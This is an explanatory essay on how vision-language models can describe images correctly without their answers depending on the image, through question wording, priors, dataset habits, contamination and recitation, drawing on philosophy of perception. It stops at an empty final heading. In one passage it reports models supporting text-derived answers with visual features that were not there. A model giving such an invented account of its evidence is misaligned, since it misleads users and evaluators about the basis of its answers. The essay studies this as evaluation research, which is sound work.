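# Why a correct image description does not show that a multimodal model perceived the image

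## What would it mean for a model to perceive an image?

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images and text as input and produces text. Such systems are the main kind of multimodal model, meaning a model that handles more than one type of input, and people use them to caption photographs, read charts and inspect medical scans. Suppose someone gives one of them a photograph of a ripe strawberry, asks what it shows, and gets back "a red strawberry". The answer is correct, and it is natural to conclude that the model saw the strawberry, or did whatever a machine does in place of seeing. But several quite different processes could have ended in the same three words:

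- The photograph settled all of it. A blue strawberry would have led to "a blue strawberry", and a lemon to "a yellow lemon".
- The shape in the photograph settled "strawberry", and "red" followed because the two words so often occur together in the text the model learned from.
- The photograph is a widely copied stock picture. It appeared in the training data many times with the caption "a red strawberry", and the model reproduced the caption.
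- The request gave the answer away. If the user typed "What colour is this strawberry?", nobody needs the picture to make a good guess.
- The model produced a plausible description of some picture or other, and this picture happened to fit it.

Here, a model perceived an image, or some feature of it, if the content of that image determined what the model's answer stated about it. This definition is functional and leaves aside whether a model has visual experience. A single answer can combine features the model perceived with features it did not, and such mixtures are probably common. For example, if a model correctly describes a red strawberry but only the fruit's shape determined its answer, the model perceived a strawberry but did not perceive that it was red.

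### From pixels to a sentence

*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides the typical vision-language model into a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that joins the two. An image goes through the encoder first, then the joining mechanism, then the language model.

Software first cuts the picture into small squares called patches. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) showed that a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, could classify images very well from a plain sequence of such patches. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) used pictures of 224 by 224 pixels and patches of 14 by 14, which makes 16 rows of 16 patches, or 256 in all. One patch of the strawberry photograph might show a bit of red skin and half a seed.

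The encoder then turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. It starts from the colour values of the pixels and, layer by layer, mixes in information from the other patches, so the vector for the bit of red skin also comes to reflect the fruit around it. Most of the open Gemma 4 models have encoders with 150 million or 550 million adjustable parameters, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), and these encoders pass on at most 1,120 vectors per picture.

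A language model cannot use these vectors directly, so a projector converts them. In *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), which presented the early LLaVA model, the projector was a single matrix $W$. Multiplying the encoder's output $Z$ by $W$ gives vectors $H = WZ$ of the same length as the language model's word vectors. The projector in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) is a small two-layer network that also merges each two-by-two block of neighbouring vectors into one. The Qwen engineers first trained only this projector, leaving the encoder and language model unchanged. When the language model received those first pictures, it therefore already contained whatever it had learned about strawberries from text.

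After the projector there is no special channel for vision. The picture's vectors go into the language model's input next to the vectors for the words of the question, and *A failure of Imagination* (2026) likens them, for one widely used model, to the vectors of any other token. (A token is a word or a piece of a word.) Through an operation known as attention, each text position draws on the positions before it, picture included. The model then computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the input and repeats. In symbols, with $v$ for the image vectors, $q$ for the question and $\theta$ for the trained weights, the probability of an answer $t_1, \dots, t_n$ is

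$$p_\theta(t_1,\dots,t_n \mid v, q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_\theta(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}, v, q).$$

The image is one argument among several here. The equation holds just as well for a model whose probabilities never change with $v$.

Some recent models have no separate encoder. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 replaces it with a single matrix multiplication on patches of 48 by 48 pixels, and the language model does the rest of the processing. Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, gave this model the same photographs with a matching caption, a mismatched caption or no caption, and compared the internal vectors for the picture. The vectors hardly differed through the first 12 of 48 layers, so these layers had in effect become an encoder. The text began to affect the vectors only in later layers.

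At each step, Gemma 4 gives a single score to each of the roughly 262,000 tokens in its vocabulary. The pixels, the wording of the question, the words already written and the associations stored in the weights all affect that score. If "red" scores highest, the model outputs the same token whichever of these raised its score. A high probability does not identify the source, since a clear photograph and a strong pattern in English text can each produce one. Asking the model where the word came from does not settle the question either, because the same process generates the reply.

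A model can still keep two inputs apart. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2026), in *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models*, found that a simple classifier could distinguish image vectors from text vectors without error as they enter the language model. They also gave models a photograph with a mismatched caption and asked for the content of one or the other. The best models almost always reported from the source named in the question. In the strawberry case, however, the model has to distinguish an input from its weights, and the weights do not arrive as a stretch of input with a marker at each end.

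### Output, truth and explanation

When a model outputs "a red strawberry," anyone can check whether that is true of the photograph by looking at it, but looking does not show what caused the model to produce those words. In most everyday testing of vision-language models, people check whether the output is true and then talk as if they had also learned why the model produced it.

Models sometimes answer questions about a picture correctly without perceiving the relevant evidence. *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) tested models on pictures in altered forms, some of them fragmented or delayed. Across the visual conditions, 39.3% of the correct answers came before the part of the picture that contained the required evidence. Those answers could not have been based on that evidence, though they may have been based on other parts of the picture. In one condition, the models answered correctly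 58.7% of the time, but got both the answer and the location of its evidence right only 9.0% of the time. This gap is harder to interpret, because a model might use the right region and still do badly at pointing to it. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) argues that if a model can answer correctly without perceiving the thing in question, accuracy on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) cannot by itself measure how well the model uses images.

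Recall is when a model produces content stored in its weights from training, whether or not the present image shows it. The prior is the answer one would expect from the question and general knowledge alone, without using the image. *Pixels Versus Priors* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) uses the word a little more narrowly, for memorised associations between objects and their visual attributes, such as strawberries and red. Neither recall nor the prior is a fault in itself. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026), the experimenters show a model a blue strawberry and ask what colour strawberries usually are. The right answer is "red", which the model has to get from memory.

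According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), "hallucination" first meant text without a basis in the input and later came to cover any fluent statement that is factually wrong. The older sense is more useful here. In that sense, a hallucination is a claim about an input that the input does not support, and it can therefore be true. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026) instructed human annotators to count a statement as a hallucination if it is inaccurate or more specific than the image allows. Under that rule, "This is a beach in Thailand" is a hallucination about a generic tropical beach, even if the beach happens to be in Thailand, while "This is a street in Paris" is acceptable when the Eiffel Tower stands in the background.

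Annotators can catch the Thai beach because nothing in the picture justifies the claim, but they cannot catch a "red" that came purely from the prior, because the strawberry really is red. Its color in the photograph supports the description but played no part in producing it. To identify this kind of accidental truth, we have to consider what caused the description, as philosophers of perception had to do for people decades before vision-language models existed.

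### Grice's clock and Lewis's light meter

Grice (1961), in *The Causal Theory of Perception*, asked what seeing a clock on a shelf requires beyond its looking to you as if a clock is there. A real clock in front of your eyes is not enough, because an expert might stimulate your brain so that you seem to see a clock on the shelf when one happens to be there. If your impression would continue unchanged after someone took the clock away, Grice thought we should deny that you saw it, because the clock played no part in causing the impression. In a second example, a mirror stands between you and a pillar and reflects another, similar pillar. Your impression matches the pillar behind the mirror, but the pillar you see is the reflected one. A model is in a comparable position if it describes the strawberry in an image by drawing on thousands of other strawberries in its training data.

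To be perceived, an object must be among the causes of your impression. Grice saw that this is not enough, because when you look at a clock, the sun and your own eyes are also among the causes of what you see, but you do not see them. One proposal was to count only causes that affect some of your impressions but not others. Grice replied with the example of several objects on a dark night, each lit by its own torch. Tampering with one torch changes the look of only one object, so the proposal would count that torch as seen even if it were hidden. He ended by requiring that the object be a cause in the way that your hand is when you look at it in good light, and he left specialists to work out what that way is.

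An image can cause a model's answer even when the content of the image doesn't determine what the answer says. The presence of image vectors might be enough to trigger a description, which the model might then draw from its prior. If a model produced "red strawberry" this way, the photograph would be a cause of the answer, because the model would not have given it without the photograph, but the redness in the photograph would not have led to the word "red".

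Lewis (1980), in *Veridical Hallucination and Prosthetic Vision*, described a case with this structure. (A veridical hallucination is what the strawberry example called an accidentally true one.) A blind man has electrodes in his brain that give him the experience of a certain landscape when switched on. A light meter on his head switches them on whenever the scene in front of him is bright enough. By chance, he is facing exactly such a landscape, and it is bright enough. The scene causes an experience that matches it, but he does not see the scene.

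Lewis argued that the man's experience lacks the dependence on the scene that seeing requires. Had the man faced a bright car park, he would have had the same experience of a landscape. Lewis's condition for seeing is roughly that there is a large class of possible scenes, divided into many separate groups, in which any scene would cause an experience that closely matches it and scenes from different groups would cause different experiences. The second half of the condition rules out matches too vague to distinguish scenes. If a model described every strawberry photograph as "a piece of fruit", whatever the colour, the description would always be true but would not distinguish any of the photographs.

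The condition can be tested on the strawberry by varying the fruit's colour, with the question and the weights fixed, and checking whether the colour word changes to match. Lewis was explicit that the condition can be met to different degrees, depending on how large the class of scenes is, how finely it divides and how close the match has to be. A model whose answers separate red from blue but not red from orange meets it to some extent. He also argued that the type of machinery matters little, since a camera, a computer and a set of electrodes could let a blind person see, provided that the dependence was there. Applying his account to models has a limit, because he was analysing the visual experience of a human subject and declined to rule on whether something without visual experience could see. The functional definition uses his pattern of dependence and also leaves that question open.

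He also argues that a long run of success does not establish perception. Veridical hallucinations could in principle go on for years and still be hallucinations, while a prosthetic eye with a loose wire might work for one moment and give genuine sight in that moment. Perception depends on the range of alternatives to the present case, and a record of past cases is at best a substitute for that range. For testing a model, a thousand photographs of ordinary strawberries, all correctly labelled "red", are a poor substitute, but a thousand strawberries in ten colours, with the same question each time, would be a rather good one.

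An experience can match a scene without being caused by it. Lewis imagined someone who hallucinates at random in front of a screen, while a computer predicts each hallucination from earlier brain states and lights up the screen to match. The scene and the experience always agree, but only because both come from the same earlier brain states. Ordinary photographs and text also have a common source. Strawberries are mostly red, so photographs usually show them as red and training text usually describes them that way. A model can therefore correctly answer "red" even if the pixels had no effect on its answer.

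### The censor

Lewis closed with a case that he admitted was hard. Your eyes work perfectly, and the scene causes a matching experience in the normal way. But a censor, perhaps outside you or perhaps in your own brain, is ready to give you the same experience if the scene is different. The censor does nothing, because the scene is already causing that experience. Lewis concluded that you do not see, because you cannot tell one scene from another and the match is luck.

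Many people find this hard to accept, and Le Catt (1982), in *Censored Vision*, replied that the case is clearly one of seeing because the censor never acts. To repair the account, Le Catt followed the causal chain in steps. A different scene would have produced a different signal partway along, say in the optic nerve, before the censor could interfere. If that different signal had somehow occurred while the censor stayed idle, a different experience would have followed. Each link depends on the one before it, even though the final experience does not depend on the original scene. Le Catt proposed that this stepwise dependence is also enough for seeing.

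A vision-language model's prior can play the same role as the censor in Lewis's story. An answer is overdetermined when the image and the prior would each have produced it alone, as with "red" for a ripe strawberry. In Lewis's story, only one cause acts while the other waits, but in a model both can affect the score of the same token together.

A made-up example shows how this affects a test. Suppose the image adds 3 points to whatever colour it shows, the prior adds 2 points to "red", and the model answers with the colour that has the highest total. For the normal photograph, "red" gets 5. If the fruit is recoloured blue, "blue" wins by 3 to 2, so the answer depends on the image. With no image, "red" still wins with 2, so the original answer did not need the image. Both results are correct, and they do not conflict. If the prior adds 4 points instead, the model calls the blue fruit "red",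 by 4 to 3, and seems blind to colour. Yet the image contributed 3 of the 7 points for the original photograph and would have been enough without the prior. Real networks do not add up their sources this neatly, but the same difficulty arises without exact addition.

Changing the image is still the best simple test. Golovanevsky and colleagues made strawberries blue by shifting the hue while keeping the texture and shading. If a model answers "blue" to such a picture, "purple" to a purple one and "red" to the original, while the question and weights stay the same, a prior that favours "red" cannot explain the pattern. This is strong evidence that the colour in the image affects the answer.

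The test works less well as a definition, because it can go wrong in both directions. If the answer stays the same when the image is changed, the image may have contributed nothing, or the prior may have outweighed its contribution once the two disagreed. If the answer changes, it is still unclear whether the model perceived the original photograph. The model might say "red" from the prior by default, with the image affecting the answer only when its colour is abnormal. Lewis's condition counts that as seeing, because the answer would have followed the scene. Someone could reasonably also require that the redness itself produced the word "red".

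Le Catt's steps suggest looking for more evidence inside the model. Experimenters can overwrite a model's internal vectors while leaving everything upstream unchanged, which nobody can do with the signals in an optic nerve. But Le Catt's repair relied on the censor being separate from the visual system. He conceded that when the censor is part of that system, neither intuition nor his corrected rule gives a clear verdict. The language model's layers carry the picture's vectors and the stored associations together, through the same weights, so for some overdetermined answers there may be no clear answer to whether the model perceived the red.

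## How can a model be right about an image without looking at it?

A model can answer correctly in at least six ways without the relevant part of the image determining the answer. Each has a different mechanism and fails under different conditions.

### The question gives the answer away

Someone who asks "Why is the man in this picture holding an umbrella?" has told the model that the picture contains a man and an umbrella, and has hinted at rain. A description that mentions all three will usually be right, and a model could write it from the question alone, because the words in the question can make the model more likely to output "umbrella", just as the pixels can.

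The wording of a question often reveals its answer unintentionally. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) examined benchmarks that test whether a model can tell when a picture does not contain the answer to a question. The experimenters trained classifiers to separate answerable from unanswerable questions using only the text. On two parts of one benchmark, the classifiers reached 100% and 99.77% on a measure where 50% is chance. The benchmark's builders had made the unanswerable questions by deleting answer options or filling in standard templates, which made these questions recognisable from their text. A model could therefore get full marks on those parts for noticing that a picture lacked the answer, without using the picture.

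Accuracy from the text alone varies a lot between models and benchmarks. *OmniVCBench* (2026) tests models with six-option questions about figures from research papers. On a sample of 300, GPT-5.6-sol answered 57.3% correctly with the figures and 34.7% without them, while random guessing gives 16.7%. Two much smaller models scored 13.7% without the figures, so they could not use whatever help the text offered. Careful question writing can make questions harder to answer without the image. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) generated its questions from the images, and six open models lost between 34 and 61 percentage points on its basic questions when the images were missing.

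### General knowledge supplies the typical case

As with red strawberries, a model that always calls bananas yellow will be right about most photographs of them.

A model can also answer questions about quantities from stored knowledge. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, give the example of "How tall is the refrigerator?", which a model can answer from the usual dimensions of refrigerators. They also tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on the multiple-choice questions of MMMU, a benchmark that demands a good deal of subject knowledge. Without the images, GPT-4o answered 52.3% correctly. In another family of models, scores on MMMU without images rose with the size of the language model. One would expect this if the answers came from stored knowledge, since larger language models generally store more of it.

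Atypical images expose models' habit of answering from prior knowledge. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) showed five models pictures of three-legged birds and five-legged mammals and asked them to count the legs. On average, they were right 2.12% of the time. Difficulty making out thin legs may explain part of this, because the models did slightly worse on birds. But they did almost as badly on large mammals, whose legs are not hard to see.

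The habit is much harder to notice with ordinary pictures. *Polytropos* (2026) compared five models' descriptions of 374 museum objects with the museums' own. The models tended to convey an object's broad tradition but not what distinguished the particular object. They described a frontal pose as a back view and visible yellow as gold. The "gold" error could be caught only because the object was yellow, since the same word would have been correct for a golden object. The museums' descriptions pointed to one particular object in 32.61% of cases, compared with 7.83% to 13.04% for the models' descriptions.

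### The dataset has habits of its own

Bananas are yellow outside the benchmark too, but other regularities exist only because of how someone put a set of questions together. In VSI-Bench, which asks spatial questions about videos of rooms, the answer to more than half of the counting questions is "2". Brown, Yang and colleagues found that when CV-Bench asks which of two objects is closer to the camera, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that involve them, and a bookcase is closer in none of the 42 questions that involve one.

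A model can learn such patterns without seeing the test questions, because training questions built from the same templates have the same patterns. When Brown, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a video model on 10,000 questions in the style of VSI-Bench about other rooms, its score rose by 20.4 points. Its score without the video rose by 18.8 points, so most of the improvement was possible without seeing the video.

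To measure how much a benchmark leaks in this way, they split the test set into five parts, trained a text-only model on the questions and answers of four, and scored it on the fifth, repeating this until every part had been the held-out one. They then subtracted the score of the same model without that training:

$$\Delta = S_{\text{trained on the other parts}} - S_{\text{untrained}}.$$

The difference was 17.9 points for VSI-Bench and 13.1 for CV-Bench. For MMMU it was −0.7, even though GPT-4o had done well there without images. So general knowledge and dataset habits are separate sources of correct answers, and a benchmark can be easy to answer from one but not from the other. Dataset habits can raise scores a lot. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small text-only model trained on a chest X-ray benchmark outscored radiologists on the benchmark's held-out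 questions.

The way a benchmark was built can also leave clues in the pixels. In one benchmark that *From Knowing to Abstaining* examined, the builders had masked parts of pictures to make questions unanswerable, and the traces of masking alone identified those pictures perfectly. A model that used these traces would need the image, and its answers would change with the image, but they would not depend on what the picture showed.

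### The training data contained the item

Contamination is the presence of test questions, images or captions in a model's training data. A stock photograph of a strawberry, copied across the web with its caption, is a simple case. It is hard to distinguish a model's memory of one particular picture from its general learning about similar pictures.

*Déjà vu Memorization in Vision–Language Models* (Jayaraman, Guo and Chaudhuri, 2024) compares two models to separate memory of a training image from knowledge of which things usually appear together. Both are CLIP-type models, which have one encoder for images and one for captions and learn to give matching pairs similar vectors. One model trained on a set of image–caption pairs, $A$, and the other on a separate set, $B$. For a caption from $A$, the researchers used each model to find the closest pictures in a third, public collection, then checked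 how many objects from the original training image appeared in them. A caption rarely lists everything in its image, so these could include objects the caption didn't mention. Both models had learned which things usually appear together, but only the model trained on $A$ had seen this pair, so any consistent advantage it had must have come from memory.

Let $P_A(z)$ be the share of objects in the first model's retrieved pictures that were really in training image $z$, and $P_B(z)$ the same for the second model. One of their measures was

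$$\text{PPG} = \frac{|\{z \in A : P_A(z) > P_B(z)\}| - |\{z \in A : P_A(z) < P_B(z)\}|}{|A|},$$

which is zero if nothing was memorised. For models trained on 10 million pairs it came to 9.1%, and a companion measure, based on the share of the original's objects that the models recovered, came to 9.2%. Memorisation fell as the training sets grew from 1 million pairs to 50 million, but it was very uneven, and the models retained a small group of pairs far more strongly than the rest. Hiding a random 30% of each caption during training cut the two measures to 3.4% and 3.8%, which suggests that much of the memory hung on the exact wording of the captions.

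These models were encoders, which do not write descriptions, and the method requires training a second model from scratch. Kokhlikyan, Jayaraman and colleagues later found a way to test released models without retraining. Released open models typically showed less memorisation overall than similar models trained on a subset of the data. This is mildly reassuring about the average photograph, but it is little evidence about heavily copied ones. *Captured by Captions* (2025) also argues that counting objects misses memory for spatial relations and visual patterns.

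Song, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Both Text and Images Leaked!*, tested whether models that answer questions about images had memorised the test items. For multiple-choice questions, they changed the order of the options, because a model that had memorised an item might also have memorised the position of the right answer. For captions, they removed key words and asked the model to fill them in, then did the same with a version that software had translated into Chinese and back. A model that relies on the picture should do about equally well on both versions. To check the first test, they mixed 1,340 questions from a science benchmark into the training data of a LLaVA model. Its accuracy rose from 61.4% to around 70%, and reordering the options then lowered it by 2 to 3 points, whereas reordering had not lowered the accuracy of a model trained without those questions.

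Song and colleagues then tested twelve models on five datasets. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 70.3% to 65.0% on the science benchmark's training questions, and Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 46.3% to 41.0% on one set of captions. Many other changes were close to zero, and on MMStar, then a new benchmark, most models did slightly better after the reordering. Song and colleagues call the contamination significant, but that description fits some model-dataset pairs much better than others.

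Their more lasting point is that contaminated text alone can let a model answer correctly without using the image. If a web page in the language model's original training text gave a test question and its answer, training made the answer more probable after the question, and this association can survive when image vectors are later added to the input. $p_\theta(t \mid v, q)$ is then high for the memorised answer $t$ whatever the image $v$ is. Removing every test image from the multimodal training data would not prevent this.

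To look for this, Song and colleagues gave six of the underlying language models questions from MMStar, whose makers had selected them to require the image. The models got the questions without the images and were told to say so if they did not know the answer. Five got between 3.4% and 13.2% right, and LLaMA2-7B got 25.6%. These results are suggestive at best. Guessing among four options would get 25% right, so the results are informative only if the instruction stopped the models from guessing. A separate check indicated that it had, but general knowledge could also account for some of the correct answers.

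Training text can also supply an answer without containing the test question. *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models* (2025) trained models on written descriptions and tested them on images, and vice versa. Facts transferred in both directions, though with considerable loss. A model that has only read about something can therefore sometimes repeat what it read when shown a picture of it.

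In *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, Park, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained models on test questions and then checked whether existing methods could detect the contamination. Most of these methods, including option shuffling, missed some contaminated models or gave inconsistent results. The researchers succeeded by generating new pictures with the same layout but a different correct answer, such as a road sign with another speed limit. Three training passes over MMStar raised Qwen2-VL-7B's score on the original pictures from 62% to 99%. On the new pictures, which were easier, the clean model scored 78% and the contaminated one 56%. The contaminated model therefore still used images to some extent, but did worse with them than before.

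Removing the image can fail as a test, as one of their LLaVA models shows. After three training passes over the same benchmark, its score with the images rose from 37.8% to 50.7%. Without them it scored 8.7%, compared with 19.4% for the clean model. It had apparently memorised the answers together with their pictures and could not retrieve them from the questions alone. Someone who compared only the scores with and without images would have concluded that the model was relying more on visual understanding.

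It is harder to say how common this is in models people use, because developers rarely publish their training data. Xu (2026), in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks*, searched a public collection of medical images for close matches to test images. In the SLAKE benchmark, 19.8% of images had an extremely close match when measured with one image encoder, but only 4.2% did with another. In a second benchmark, VQA-RAD, the figure was under 0.9%. Xu treats these matches as a sign of shared sources, not as proof that particular images were copied. There are also indirect signs, such as Asadi and colleagues' finding that just naming the dataset improves models' scores.

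### The model recognises the subject and recites the rest

With a famous painting, perception and recall can each do part of the work. The image leads the model to identify the painting, and the model then writes down what texts about that painting usually mention. If $k(v)$ is the painting that the model takes image $v$ to show, a recited detail $d$ obeys

$$p(d \mid v, q) \approx p(d \mid k(v), q).$$

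Once the model has chosen $k$, the rest of the image does not affect $d$. If the model identifies two pictures as the same painting, it will give the same details for both, however much the pictures differ.

Recitation is unusually easy to mistake for perception in this case because the image is a cause of everything in the description. If the painting were replaced with another famous one, every sentence would change to match, which looks like the dependence that Lewis required for seeing. But the dependence is coarse, because the description would stay the same if a figure were removed from the painting.

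When a model misidentifies an image, it becomes possible to see that it is reciting from memory. In *GalleryGPT*, Bin, Hu and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model with image input, a little-known picture of an astronomer and asked it to analyze the picture's form. GPT-4V mistook the picture for Vermeer's *The Astronomer* and wrote partly about that painting. They named this pattern "recognize-then-analyze". GPT-4V also got some details of the actual picture right, so its answer drew on both the picture and what it remembered about Vermeer's painting.

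The same team then used recitation to create training data. They gave GPT-4 and Gemini the titles and artists of famous paintings, without the images, and asked for analyses of colour, composition, light and other visual features. They paired the resulting paragraphs, about 50,000 in all, with the paintings to train their own model. A model given only a painting's title and artist can evidently describe its visual features well enough for the description to serve as training material.

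Famous works make it easier for a model to be right without looking, because the training data contain so many copies of them. Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* still appears in LAION, a large public collection of web images, even after near-duplicates are removed. *The Persistence of Cultural Memory* (2025) found it there on posters, mugs, T-shirts and tote bags, each different enough that the filter did not remove it.

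*Mandela-Bench* (Bao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides the best current evidence. It tested 36 models on edited versions of famous photographs, film stills and paintings. One experiment replaced a public figure's face with an artificial one and asked who was in the picture. Six models named the original person at least half the time, and one did so in 72.7% of its answers. Taken alone, this evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the hair, clothes and occasion remained, and a person might also name a president from the car and the crowd.

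When shown only the face, Kimi-K3, one of the models, could tell the replacement from the original in 55 of 119 cases. In those 55 cases, it still judged the whole photograph authentic 63.6% of the time. It could detect the difference but often failed to use it when the face appeared in the familiar scene.

The experimenters also tried to make scenes unrecognisable by cropping them. They took 145 photographs into which they had inserted someone who could not have been there, away from the main subject. They gave the models either the whole photograph or a crop around the edited part, with the same caption naming the true event and date. Kimi-K3 averaged 61.4% across forged and genuine pictures with the whole photograph and 74.6% with the crop. All 21 models that usually recognised the scenes and caught at least some of the forgeries identified the inserted person in more of their explanations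 when they had the crop. The crop could also have helped simply by leaving less to search through. Models that seldom recognised the scenes gained almost nothing from it, which is some evidence against that explanation, but it is not decisive because those models rarely identified the inserted person under any condition.

Memory could also help a model identify an edit, provided the model used what the picture showed as well. One edit added a figure to Leonardo's *The Last Supper*, which only someone who knows the original can recognise as an addition. When asked only whether a picture was authentic and why, Gemini-3.8-Flash correctly identified the change in 66.0% of the edited artworks and film images, Kimi-K3 in 26.9% and GPT-5.6 in 17.9%.

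Suppose someone uploads an untitled scan of an old print of *The Last Supper* and asks a model to describe it. The model gives this accurate reply, invented here as an example: "This is Leonardo da Vinci's *The Last Supper*, painted in the 1490s in a convent dining hall in Milan. Jesus sits at the centre of a long table, with six disciples on each side. He has just announced that one of them will betray him. Judas clutches a small bag. Behind them, three windows open onto a landscape. A pale scratch runs across the lower left corner of the print."

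| Clause | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It is Leonardo's *The Last Supper* | Seen | The request did not name the painting, so the identification almost certainly came from the image |
| Painted in the 1490s, in a convent dining hall in Milan | Recalled | The scene shows neither its date nor the building around it |
| Jesus at the centre, six disciples on each side | Undetermined | Visible, and also in countless texts about the painting |
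| He has just announced a betrayal | Recalled | The picture shows gestures, but the words come from the Gospels and commentary |
| Judas clutches a small bag | Undetermined | Visible, and a detail that commentators like to mention |
| Three windows open onto a landscape | Undetermined | Visible, and in many written descriptions |
| A pale scratch in the lower left corner | Seen | No text about the painting could report damage to this print |

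Every clause is true. The bag is small and easy to miss, but a guidebook would point it out, so the model could have mentioned it without looking carefully. The scratch is far better evidence of looking because it has no art-historical interest, and a guidebook would be unlikely to mention it. "Undetermined" means that the evidence here doesn't show whether the model used the image, its memory or both.

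One way to resolve some of the undetermined clauses is to test what the model can recite without the image. In *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-5 to describe nine well-known film posters from their titles alone. The descriptions failed 45% of the requirements on a checklist, mostly because details were wrong or invented. When the same system drew the posters from memory, it failed only about 6%. It evidently stored far more about how the posters look than it could put into words. So if a model never mentions three windows when given only the title, but does when given the picture, that detail probably came from the picture. This test will settle fewer cases for paintings than for posters, because people have written much more about paintings.

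*Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that how well a model could describe a cultural concept in words did not reliably predict whether it could identify the concept in an image. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models tested, description improved by about 29 points and recognition by 11. If this holds more widely, larger models will be able to say much more from stored knowledge about the things they recognise, while their recognition improves more slowly.

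### An invented detail happens to be true

A model that does not recognise an artwork may still describe it confidently. In *Speaking images* (2025), a Llama model described works by famous and obscure artists, and tended to make up a story when it did not seem to recognise the work. Some parts of a made-up story will be true.

Suppose a model adds ten invented details to a description, and each has an independent 30% chance of fitting the picture. The chance that at least one fits is $1 - 0.7^{10}$, or about 97%. The chance that all ten fit is $0.3^{10}$, or about six in a million. Luck can therefore easily explain one correct detail in a long description, but it is a very poor explanation for a long description that is correct throughout. Real details are not independent, since a model that correctly guesses "kitchen" will probably be right about the sink too, but the gap between the two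 probabilities remains large.

A model can also answer correctly for other reasons and invent the visual evidence. Asadi and colleagues found cases in which models given no image answered a question correctly and supported the answer with visual features that did not exist. The answer may have come from the question's wording or from general knowledge. If someone compares the model's account with the real image, some of the invented features may happen to match it.

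### Removing, swapping and editing the image

In an ordinary test, all of these sources lead to the same correct answer. A tester can tell them apart by changing the image and keeping the question the same. The table gives the behaviour expected when a model relies on each source alone.

| Source of the answer | Image removed | Different image supplied | Relevant detail edited |
|---|---|---|---|
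| What the image shows | Answer lost, apart from guesses | Answer follows the new image | Answer follows the edit |
| Wording of the question | Answer stays | Answer stays | Answer stays |
| Typical case | Stays if the question names the kind of thing | Changes only if the kind of thing changes | Answer stays |
| Habits of the dataset's text | Answer stays | Answer stays | Answer stays |
| Memorised test item | Stays if the text is the cue, lost if the picture is | Same as for removal | Old answer tends to stay |
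| Recognition and recitation | Lost, unless the question names the subject | Changes with the subject | Old detail stays |
| Invention | Some other detail, or the same one by habit | No systematic relation to the image | No systematic relation to the edit |

Finding out whether a model relies on a question's wording or on dataset habits requires changing the text rather than the image. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) tests models on four versions of each multiple-choice question: the full version, one without the question, one without the image, and one with only the answer options. A model that does well with only the options must be using clues in them. If it does well only when the question is added back, still without the image, it is more likely using the wording or general knowledge. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) ran similar controls on recent models that take text,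 images and sound. They scored 9 to 23 points above chance with text alone and roughly 45 to 55 points above chance with all inputs, so text accounted for less than half of their above-chance performance on that benchmark.

Removing the image does not show whether a model perceived it or recited its contents from memory. A model that recites the contents of *The Last Supper* stops giving them when the picture is removed, just as a model that perceives them does. Swapping in another painting does not separate the two either. Only an edit within the painting does, and even then an unchanged answer might mean that the model failed to detect the edit. In tests with altered optical illusions, *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributed GPT-5's unchanged answers to memory and those of some Qwen models to weak visual processing.

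## Why does training let a model ignore the image?

In visual question answering, a system gets a photograph and a question about it and has to give a short answer. Early systems did fairly well by learning which answers were common. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reports that in VQA, one of the most widely used datasets, "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those beginning "How many". Answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a", without reading the rest or looking at the picture, would have been right 87% of the time. This is because the people who wrote the questions could see the pictures, and they rarely asked about something like a clock tower unless the picture contained one.

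Goyal and colleagues tried to fix this by adding a second picture to each question. Workers looked at 24 similar pictures and chose one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. A system that uses only the question must then get at least one of the two wrong. *Yin and Yang* (2015) had already done this for yes-or-no questions about clip-art scenes, where a text-only system could then do no better than chance. Photographs were harder to balance. For 22% of the questions, the workers found no suitable picture, often because the alternative was rare, as with bananas that are not yellow. A text-only system scored 48% on the old dataset and still scored 43% on the new one after retraining. One system that did use pictures gave the same answer to both members of a pair 49.4% of the time, down from 59.9%. (In about 9% of cases, the two pictures turned out to have the same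 answer after all.)

The remedy therefore weakened the habit but did not end it. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (*Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, 2017) pointed out that the common answers in the new training questions were still common in the test questions, so learning them still improved test scores. They re-sorted the questions so that the common answers differed between training and testing. The accuracy of the 2016 VQA challenge winner fell from 59.7% to 36.3%, and that of another widely used system fell from 52.0% to 25.0%. Any reliance on answer frequencies lowers the score on this test, even for a system that also uses the picture, so the falls overstate how much these systems ignored the picture.

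The rebalanced dataset is still in use. *DatBench* (2026) gave its questions to 27 recent models without the pictures, and over 70% of the questions, including "What color is the toilet?", were answered correctly by at least one model. That figure is inflated by chance, since 27 guesses at a yes-or-no question will almost always include a right one. Current models do use images, and those in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* did much worse without them. But ten years of better data and much larger models have not stopped models from answering from the question alone, which suggests that something in the training itself allows it.

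### What ignoring the image costs

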